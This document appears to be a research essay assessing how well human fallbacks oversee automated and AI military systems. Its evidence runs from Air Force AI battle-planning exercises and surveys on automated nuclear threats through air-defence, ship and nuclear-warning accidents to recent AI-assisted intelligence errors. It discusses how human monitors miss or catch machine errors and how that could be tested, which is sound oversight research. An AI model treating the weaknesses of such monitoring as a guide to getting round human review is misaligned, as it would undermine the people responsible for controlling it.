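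Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) covers the first exercise. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) covers the second, as does Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which includes less flattering details. The figures for the third come from an official account, DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tools in a larger exercise called MASH, described in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026).

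| Exercise | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible against a target | Teams with tools decided seven times faster than people alone | Tools gave three times as many valid solutions, with error rates on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, people three in 16 minutes | On par with people overall, with 70% of recommendations valid in one case |
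| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a full course of action | Tools took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, against 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One crew completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one | Analysis still under way when reported |

The speed gains are too large to dismiss, even though people in DASH 1 always worked without the tools first and so had some practice by the time they received them. The exercises do not show whether human review improves the machines' plans, because none of the published results compares a tool's plans before and after a person has reviewed them. The first two exercises compared people with and without tools, and the headline figures from the third compare people with machines.

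In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gives several reasons to be cautious about treating the gap between 97% and 48% in DASH 3 as a case for leaving planning to AI. The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, including some in space and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the human planners forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked all this material so that its software could process it. Planning a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

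The 97% is also the best result among several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

Still, suppose a planning tool really does produce workable plans 97% of the time. If wrongly accepting a plan and wrongly rejecting one did equal harm, a reviewer would have to be more than 32 times as likely to reject an unworkable plan as a workable one to improve the results. Few reviewers could manage that. But in planning, the two errors usually do unequal harm. When a tool offers ten plans, rejecting a good one does little harm because nine remain, whereas carrying out a bad one may get people killed. A suspicious reviewer may therefore be much more useful in planning than in air defence.

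The reviewer must also be able to spot bad plans. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors in DASH 2 were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. But two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, checking 6,000 solutions would take one person more than 16 hours. Software would therefore have to choose which plans the reviewer sees, and the reviewer would never see a good plan that the software ranked too low.

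Errors can also accumulate when tools are linked. In MASH, one tool worked out possible actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third turned the matches into plans. If each step were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, the whole sequence would be right about 91% of the time. At 70% per step, it would be right about 34% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final plan may have trouble telling that it is based on a mistake made two steps earlier.

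None of the published accounts of these exercises mentions anyone making a tool fail on purpose. The closest is a task in MASH in which operators were asked to stress-test the AI's decision logic and report its limitations to developers sitting directly behind them (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission dominance*). This is a good way to improve software, but people told to look for faults will probably find more than people trying to win a battle. By the DASH exercise of July 2026, the Air Force was reporting data on operators' workload, but not a catch rate (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

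Planting faults would not be difficult. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully model the weather, so staff announced events such as airfield closures and delays by hand (white carding). They could use the same method to add a few flawed plans to the tool's recommendations, such as one that relies on a sensor that cannot see through the forecast cloud, and count how many the crews notice.

### When an opponent can see the fallback

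A human fallback may be a strategic disadvantage even if it works perfectly. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation and the leader who made it can always back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing a nuclear launch to a computer could make the threat more believable in the same way, since a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account.

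They tested this with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, Russia threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores the warning, and Vladimir Putin would make the decision. In another, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. The respondents were 800 British citizens in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

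In the first group of citizens, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more opposed to crossing Russia's red line. MPs put the chance at just under 40% in both cases, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the effects modest and the results somewhat inconsistent.

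A change in wording between the two public surveys is especially relevant to human fallbacks. In the first survey, respondents read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second survey omitted this because a real system might well include an override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant. We would expect this result if the possibility of a human veto weakens an automated threat, but it is only a hint because the surveys used different samples and neither described an automated system with a known human veto. Adding that version would be an easy way to measure how much a visible fallback weakens the threat.

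If a human veto does reduce a leader's influence, it is because the other side is more afraid of a system that the leader can no longer stop. Whether that loss is bad depends on who is making the threat. Few people outside Russia would mind if a veto made Russian nuclear blackmail over Estonia less effective. But the loss might matter to a country that relies on the threat of retaliation to deter attacks, and some American strategists have argued that the United States should build an automated response system for that purpose.

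Even then, the fallback could be well worth having. Suppose a visible human veto makes an opponent nine percentage points less likely to back down, which assumes that governments' behaviour would shift as much as MPs' opinions did. Suppose also that an accidental nuclear launch would be 1,000 times as bad for the threatening country as a failed threat. The veto would be worth having if it reduced the chance of an accidental launch during the crisis by more than about one in 11,000.

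A government might try to avoid the choice by announcing that a machine is in charge while secretly keeping a human veto. Schwartz and Horowitz note that outsiders would find it extremely hard to verify an automated launch system, and that governments would have an incentive to bluff about having one. A promise that a human will always decide is just as hard to verify, so an opponent may not believe there is a human fallback even when there is one.

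## Accident records and investigations from aviation, ships, air defence and nuclear warning

Accident records include machine faults that exercise organisers rarely introduce, and after a serious accident investigators may reconstruct second by second what each person saw and did. But each investigation describes a single outcome. Judging whether the human fallback helped also requires knowing how often the same system worked safely with and without it, and very few military records allow that comparison.

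### Drones landed by hand and automatically

In the 2000s, US Air Force pilots landed Predator drones by remote control, while the Army flew closely related drones using automatic landing equipment and operators whose training was much cheaper. In 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing acquisition chief, said the Air Force's insistence on pilots had caused unnecessary crashes. The comparison is less useful than it should be because news outlets reported different versions of Young's figures and his staff later corrected them, according to The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009).

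According to corrected figures reproduced on DIY Drones, a hobbyists' website, the Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in serious accidents. Apparently about 15% of those losses, or about ten aircraft, happened during landing, so even perfect automatic landing could not have prevented the dozens of crashes Young reportedly had in mind. The figures don't include accidents per landing for manual or automatic landing, so they cannot show which was safer.

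The services also differed in where they controlled their aircraft. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) describes how Air Force crews at Kandahar launched each Predator, handed it by satellite link to pilots in Nevada, and took it back for landing. The Army kept control within the theatre. A higher Air Force accident rate might therefore be due to the handovers, or to the strong winds its crews reported, rather than to landing by hand.

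Overall accident rates don't isolate the effect of automatic landing, because they include accidents unrelated to how an aircraft lands. The Army's Gray Eagle, which takes off and lands automatically, had 12 serious accidents in about 77,000 flight hours in 2017, or 15.5 per 100,000 hours. But C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) attributes at least 11 of the aircraft's 35 worst accidents to engine problems and seven to lost radio links.

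Automatic backups can also work against a pilot who is landing by hand. U.S. Air Force investigators describe an MQ-9 drone whose ground station lost the link three seconds after a normal touchdown. The aircraft automatically went to full power to take off again, while the pilot's throttle lever stayed at idle. The accident cost $21.5 million.

### When the machine is the fallback for the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a machine that takes over from a person, has the best safety record of any military fallback. US Air Force F-16 fighters have used it since late 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up sharply without waiting for the pilot, who can override it.

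*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots by about 2019. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn and regained consciousness when the aircraft was already recovering, so no human fallback in the cockpit could have started the recovery.

DefenceTalk reports that Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. That is about 2.6 crashes a year, close to the 2.5 or so saves a year credited to the system. This makes the claimed saves believable, since they are supposed to have replaced such crashes. Calculating the reduction in risk would also require the flight hours in both periods and the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. Some of the pilots counted as saved might have pulled up without the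 system.

The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this type, but the saves do not establish that figure. The Air Force still uses the system, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining it in March 2026.

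The system's design explains much of its apparent success. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. It therefore waits until almost any conscious pilot would want to pull up, so it rarely overrides the pilot wrongly. It also has different information from the pilot, whose sense of balance may be badly wrong. AFRL notes that it relies on GPS and its terrain database, so dizziness and fixation on a target don't affect it, though enemy interference with GPS might.

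A person who backs up a machine can seldom meet these conditions. People need time to work out what is happening, so they have to step in earlier, when it is less clear that anything is wrong. For some tasks, the military has decided that people should not step in at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the right angle for the climb, and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. In its manual, the Navy tells pilots to watch closely but "attempt to remain out of the loop". Kahn gives no accident rates, so this is evidence only of what the Navy believes about the risk.

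### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was confronting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft approached from Iran. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft by radar, helps classify them and matches weapons to targets. The crew mistook the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The ship's two missiles destroyed the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board.

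The airliner was climbing, and Aegis had the correct altitude. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that the official investigation concluded the system had supplied accurate data. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) makes the stronger claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The Stanley Center, a policy organisation, instead says that Aegis wrongly labelled the airliner a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to object. That version conflicts with the investigation's findings as the other two works report them. Vincennes is therefore a poor example of automation bias, although writers on military AI sometimes use it as one.

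It looks more like a wrongful override by a crew under great stress. The ship was fighting surface vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. Investigators and Congress settled on "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, meaning that people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit that expectation.

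Yet the crew could not easily check whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which was the most important fact. The display gave its altitude but not the trend, so operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on a scratch pad, during a battle. One later explanation is that they mistook the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude.

Another explanation attributes more of the error to the software. Ships that share radar data label each aircraft with a track number. A later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, which Ding summarises, suggests that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to one that a nearby ship had assigned, and that 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When someone on the Vincennes asked what 4474 was doing, the correct answer was that it was descending. If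 so, each item of data was accurate, but the crew was still misled because nothing alerted them that 4474 now referred to a different aircraft.

Aegis might still have fired on Flight 655 if the crew had left the decision to it. In its most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets criteria people have set in advance, so the outcome would have depended on those criteria.

### The Patriot shootdowns

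Fifteen years later, the US Army's Patriot air defence system failed in nearly the opposite way. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its two crew. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired at it, causing no casualties. About a week after that, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

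In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had little need to tell friends from enemies. Patriot worked at lower altitudes among friendly aircraft, and its first operating instructions told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step, so crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. In Hawley's view, its apparent success made the Army complacent. The Army then cut the training and experience of its crews.

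In the Tornado case, Patriot identified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, which the crew had authority to shoot in self-defence. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. They also had the authority to refuse, but almost no grounds for doing so. The main independent check was the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, and Patriot handled those signals badly. Testers had already found that the system could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but according to Ding nobody corrected the fault or told operators about it in training.

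Commanders then added a human check by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The order was meant to allow a second look at each target.

The F/A-18 was shot down under this new rule. Interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer coordinating several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

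Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, write that in both shootdowns people were in the loop and had the final decision to fire. On Hawley's account, that is only formally true of the second. Somebody had to act before the missile could launch, but did not know that the action was a decision to fire. The check also put the human decision at the wrong point. A second look helps only if it comes with new information or more time, and nothing in Hawley's account suggests that the standby rule gave the tactical director either.

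An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to obtain approval, and by luck no more arrived. The stricter rule's apparent success therefore doesn't show how many attacks it would have let through.

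### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Aegis and Patriot have similar modes. Each system can leave identification to the crew, identify targets automatically but leave firing to the crew, or fire automatically unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare how the US Navy used these modes on Aegis with how the US Army used them on Patriot.

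The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics found that training consisted of rote drills that required little judgment. Researchers described a culture of trusting the system without question. In the Navy, several qualified sailors took part in identifying an aircraft, even when the system could do so automatically, and a training manual included a warning that identification equipment might fail.

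The CSET comparison uses the two services to show that organisations can create or reduce automation bias through doctrine and training. This is plausible and fits the accidents. The Army trusted the machine and accepted its false targets, whereas the Navy relied on its people, who lost sight of correct data. But the comparison covers only two services and a handful of accidents, 15 years apart, and the tasks differed. Patriot crews faced missiles over land with many friendly aircraft nearby, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle near civilian air traffic. Either service might have had the same accident under the other's doctrine.

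The Navy half of the comparison is weaker still because the CSET study quotes a manual from 1991, which cannot show how the Navy had trained the Vincennes crew three years earlier. Even though it dates from after the shootdown of Flight 655, the manual also states that if time is short and an aircraft does not return the correct identification signal, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Scepticism towards a machine protects an unknown aircraft only if the rule is to hold fire when in doubt.

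### USS John S. McCain

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on August 21, 2017, killing ten of the destroyer's sailors. The crew wrongly believed that the destroyer's steering had broken, and their attempts to recover turned the ship into the tanker's path.

The USS John S McCain had a computer-assisted steering mode for normal use and a backup manual mode. In the normal mode, two people in different places had to act to move control from one station to another. In backup manual, any station could take the steering without permission from the station that had it, which makes sense for an emergency in which the bridge cannot respond. But the captain had put the ship in backup manual before entering the strait. He told investigators that it gave a more direct connection and that the crew was more comfortable with it. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB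 Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) reports that using backup manual was common on the McCain and similar ships.

The timeline comes from *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. The helm and lee helm were neighbouring stations on the bridge, and aft steering was an emergency station towards the stern.

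| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 04:36 | The captain orders the change to backup manual mode |
| 05:20 | The crew begins to move control of engine speed from the helm to the lee helm, because the helmsman is struggling to steer and manage speed together |
| 05:20:40 | Steering has moved to the lee helm as well, without anyone intending it |
| 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering. The tanker is less than 0.3 nautical miles away |
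| 05:22 | The captain orders the ship to slow down, but only the left engine slows, which sharpens the turn to the left |
| 05:23 | Aft steering takes control, the helm takes it back, and aft steering takes it again with the rudder 33 degrees to the left |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker hits the ship's left side |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder to the right against the current. The wheel stopped working because another station had the steering, and the ship drifted left. Nobody checked which station had control. The Diplomat (2017) counts five needless transfers of steering in two minutes. The lee helmsman did not realise that transferring the engine controls had also unlinked the two throttles. Nobody noticed for more than a minute that the throttles no longer matched.

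The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, mainly blamed poor oversight by the Navy, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) names the backup manual mode as a contributing cause because it allowed one person to transfer the steering by accident. The NTSB recommended that such ships use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. The manual mode gave people more direct control but removed a safeguard, as Sagan's argument about redundancy would predict.

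The ship also had a fallback. The first step in the emergency procedure was to press an override button at the bridge console. PassageMaker reproduces the NTSB's finding that pressing it would have restored control and likely avoided the collision. Nobody pressed it because, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog post that summarises the American reports, the helmsman thought the button would send control to aft steering, and the officer in charge of the watch believed the ship was already in the mode the button would select.

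Gaps in training largely explain both the first mistake and the failure to recover. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate had come from a ship with a different steering system. The Navy's qualification did not require them to show that they could transfer control, and the written procedures did not describe how to do it. The bridge team had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous day. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen controls had made the errors more likely.

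The captain preferred the backup mode partly because of the automation itself. Ding reports that the captain had been unable to understand some of its functions during sea trials. If officers don't understand the software an armed force gives them, they may operate manually more often than planned, using modes designed for emergencies.

The average danger added by the backup mode is unknown. Ships used it routinely, so many passages in that mode must have been safe. The features that let the McCain's stations take the steering from one another might also save a ship whose bridge really had lost control. The investigation shows how a fallback can cause an accident, but it cannot show how often one prevents an accident.

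### False warnings of nuclear attack

In nuclear warning, people have correctly rejected the machine's output, at least in the cases that became public. Evidence from outside the faulty part of the system helped them do so.

On November 9, 1979, US warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training tape had entered the live system. Ding adds that a ground station had a momentary circuit failure at the same time. American forces began preparing to respond. Officers then checked the satellites and radars that should have detected such an attack and found no sign of one.

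On June 3, 1980, displays at American command posts showed incoming missiles, but the number kept changing and differed between posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had detected no attack, and technicians later traced the false numbers to a faulty chip in communications equipment.

In both cases the fault was between the sensors and the screen. People could check the sensors, but an operator with only the final display would have had much less evidence. The 1980 alarm was also easier to doubt because its numbers made no sense. A subtler fault, or false data from an enemy, might have made every screen show a consistent attack.

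The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983 was harder to check because the fault was in the satellite system's detection. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently registered as missile launches. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence, while a siren sounded and a red screen flashed the word "launch". Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer, was responsible for alerting the leadership, but he reported a malfunction instead.

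Petrov's reasons are known mainly from his own later statements. He spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut" and said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He also said in interviews that five missiles seemed too few for a first strike and that ground radars had not confirmed them. The radars were the independent evidence, but they could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, so the lack of early confirmation was only weak evidence against an attack.

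If the odds really seemed even to him, he decided which mistake would be worse, and did not detect an error in the sense that "catch rate" implies. That judgement may be exactly what one wants from a person in his position, but it differs from the popular story that he knew the machine was wrong. A different officer with the same evidence might have followed the rules, and one case isn't enough to estimate how many would.

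It is also uncertain how much depended on Petrov, who did not control any weapons. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to believe the report and the leadership would have had to order a launch, perhaps while the radars still showed nothing. They might have decided not to launch, or the report might have started preparations that American satellites would have noticed. The incident supports the claim that a person can block a false warning at one stage of the warning process. The stronger claim, that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, depends on a guess about what others would have done.

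### Did the operators cause these accidents?

The official inquiries mostly looked at crews. The U.S. Navy attributed the McCain collision mainly to complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedure. Ding's rival explanation is that officials and contractors had made such accidents likely years before the operators arrived.

Most US military software came from a waterfall process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users test it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because displays confuse users, developers do not learn how soldiers will really operate the system, and users find hazards too late for developers to fix them.

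Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, argued in the 1970s that the display of the Aegis system, later used on the Vincennes, should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, and he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the requirements with the developers in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. Government auditors, who finished their interviews before the shootdown, found that crews in Aegis tests could often guess when and from where the next threat would come. The official 153-page report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

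The Patriot missile system also had known faults that were not fixed in time. A Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that the Army had never properly fixed the identification problem, which had already appeared in training. In 1991, a different fault kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. The battery's software tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. The engineers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long. A human veto could not have prevented these deaths because it can only stop the system from firing.

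The developers of the McCain's steering system had not consulted the Navy's own specialists in how people use equipment. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred physical throttles to touch screens.

Ding's counterexample is the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had developed it in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the unit repaired it within 12 hours, and the operation went on to complete 2,627 flights. This is weak support for a theory about accidents, as Ding partly concedes. It was a single 17-day mission, and a scheduling error would have done far less harm than a mistaken missile launch.

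The waterfall process also cannot by itself explain why the Vincennes fired and other Aegis ships did not. If nearly all military software of the period was developed this way, then so was the software in the many systems that never had a notable accident. Testing the theory would require accident rates for comparable systems developed with and without the waterfall process. Ding does show that designers or testers knew of several decisive hazards beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with blaming careless crews alone, or with Perrow's view that such accidents arise from interactions nobody could foresee.

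This makes the accidents weaker evidence against a human fallback, because a crew that could see the airliner's rate of climb might well have held fire. It also means that an armed force cannot get a working fallback just by assigning someone to the console. Hawley reached a similar view after 35 years with Patriot. Air defence had long required "positive human control", but nobody ever defined the term clearly, and in practice decision makers considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the control station.

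### The cases that never enter the record

Investigations begin when something has gone badly wrong. If a Patriot operator notices a false target and does not fire, there is probably no report. Hawley mentions that crews described close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, but only as anecdotes. Had those close calls been recorded systematically, they might have shown how often people caught the machine's errors, or how often they were just lucky.

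The selection of cases can make a human fallback look anywhere from useless to perfect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 100 dangerous errors over ten years and its operators catch 90 of them, a catch rate of 90%. The accident files will contain only the ten they missed, so the catch rate calculated from those files will be 0%. A book of famous close calls might contain five of the 90 they caught, which would give a catch rate of 100%.

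Survivorship bias is most extreme in the records of nuclear warning. A failure to reject a false alarm might have left nobody to write about it, so the surviving accounts are almost certain to be successes. Secrecy hides other incidents, and the countries that publish least about their warning systems may have worse records than those that publish more.

The number of uneventful uses is usually missing too. Hawley counts two shootdowns among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, while Ding counts three friendly fire incidents among 12, including the one in which the F-16 fired at the Patriot. These counts suggest that roughly a fifth or a quarter of engagements went wrong. But the chance that Patriot would shoot at a passing friendly aircraft was far lower, because crews also tracked friendly aircraft and let them go. If they tracked 10,000 such flights, again an invented number, two shootdowns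 would be a rate of one in 5,000. The available figures help in judging how far to trust a decision to fire, but not how dangerous it was to fly nearby.

Drone landings have the reverse problem. Unmanned Systems Technology (2013) repeats the manufacturer's announcement that the Gray Eagle had completed 20,000 successful automatic launches and recoveries. This figure counts only successes, so the accident rate could be one in 20,000 or one in 200.

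Auto GCAS avoids part of this problem because an automatic recovery is a distinct event, so investigators can replay the flight data and judge whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. A person who keeps a machine's error from causing harm often does so by taking no action or by asking a colleague to look again, and a log of button presses alone would record neither.

The files also cover causes selectively. Ding observes that military operators usually staff accident boards and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, so the boards seldom examine why the system was designed as it was. A count of accidents by official cause would therefore overstate operator error, and an argument for removing operators based on that count would leave out much of the machine's contribution.

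## AI-supported intelligence and targeting in recent wars

Much of the public evidence about human checks on AI in the most recent wars comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists, whereas accident boards usually publish their findings eventually. Articles about the Chinese ship mostly repeat one CNN report, and much of the coverage of the school strike in Iran draws on one Bloomberg News investigation. The number of outlets that report a claim is therefore a poor guide to how well established it is.

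### A false report about a Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment.

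Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the most detailed version of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

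The analyst had the first chance to catch the error and was probably the person best placed to compare the chatbot's answer with the original intelligence. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but the public accounts do not show whether the analyst checked the answer or whether the intelligence was clear enough to show that it was wrong. If the analyst read an ambiguous intercept and drew the same wrong conclusion as the chatbot, that would be a more ordinary mistake than automation bias.

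The officials who received the report had less information to judge it by. It had the usual format and came from a trained analyst, so they had no obvious reason to doubt it. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers behind the wargames on nuclear cyber exploits, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it. The analyst's involvement may even have made the chatbot's error more dangerous, because officers might have been warier of raw chatbot output.

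The officials who stopped the operation checked how the report was produced, not only whether its conclusion seemed reasonable. They also had time, since a cargo ship cannot get far in a few hours. It is unclear why they checked. If a closer review is routine before any boarding, it would probably catch the next such error too, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed how the military verified the report before it reached the people preparing the operation.

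Both sides of the debate can cite this case. People with the authority to stop the operation did so before anyone boarded the ship, which is what a human fallback is for. But the analyst and the officials who first acted on the report had missed the error, and China might have noticed the aircraft before anyone caught it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports, citing CNN's sources, that comparable errors had happened before. Nobody can calculate a catch rate without knowing how many there were and how many got through.

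CNN's sources also said that the military has no single standard for checking information produced by AI. Labeling such information would be a first step, but may achieve little by itself. In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect. A link to the original manifest and intercepts would at least let readers check the information.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed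 to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Accounts of how the school became a target depend mostly on unnamed sources. The fullest is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which quotes officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. Albergotti's earlier *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Just Security mentions another report that commanders bypassed warnings. Together, these accounts describe several points where someone might have prevented the strike.

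| Possible check | What reportedly happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target database | The site was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Officials involved in the investigation; satellite images confirm that the site had changed |
| An analyst's warning | An analyst noted changes as early as 2019, in a system with no connection to the main targeting database | Bloomberg report |
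| Review 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Reviewers would normally confirm each target, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images | Former officials describing usual practice |
| Civilian-harm review | Nobody from the specialist team looked at the site | Officials involved in the investigation |
| Decision by commanders | They bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence | Reporting mentioned by Just Security |

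The accounts agree that people had produced the target data and that the data were wrong. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have exposed it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. On Albergotti's view, the military needed more automation in its checks. But Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, and much of the article describes how the military normally handles such a target, not what it did with this one.

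The officials in the *Los Angeles Times* account also said that some personnel relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Central Command was using Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to support targeting and command. The school site went into Maven with its old military classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

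Both statements could be true. Some personnel would then have relied on the software to find bad data, while the company relied on the government to supply good data. This resembles Sagan's shirking mechanism, except that some of the reliance was on software that nobody had built to find bad data. Missing the bad data would also be an omission error, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

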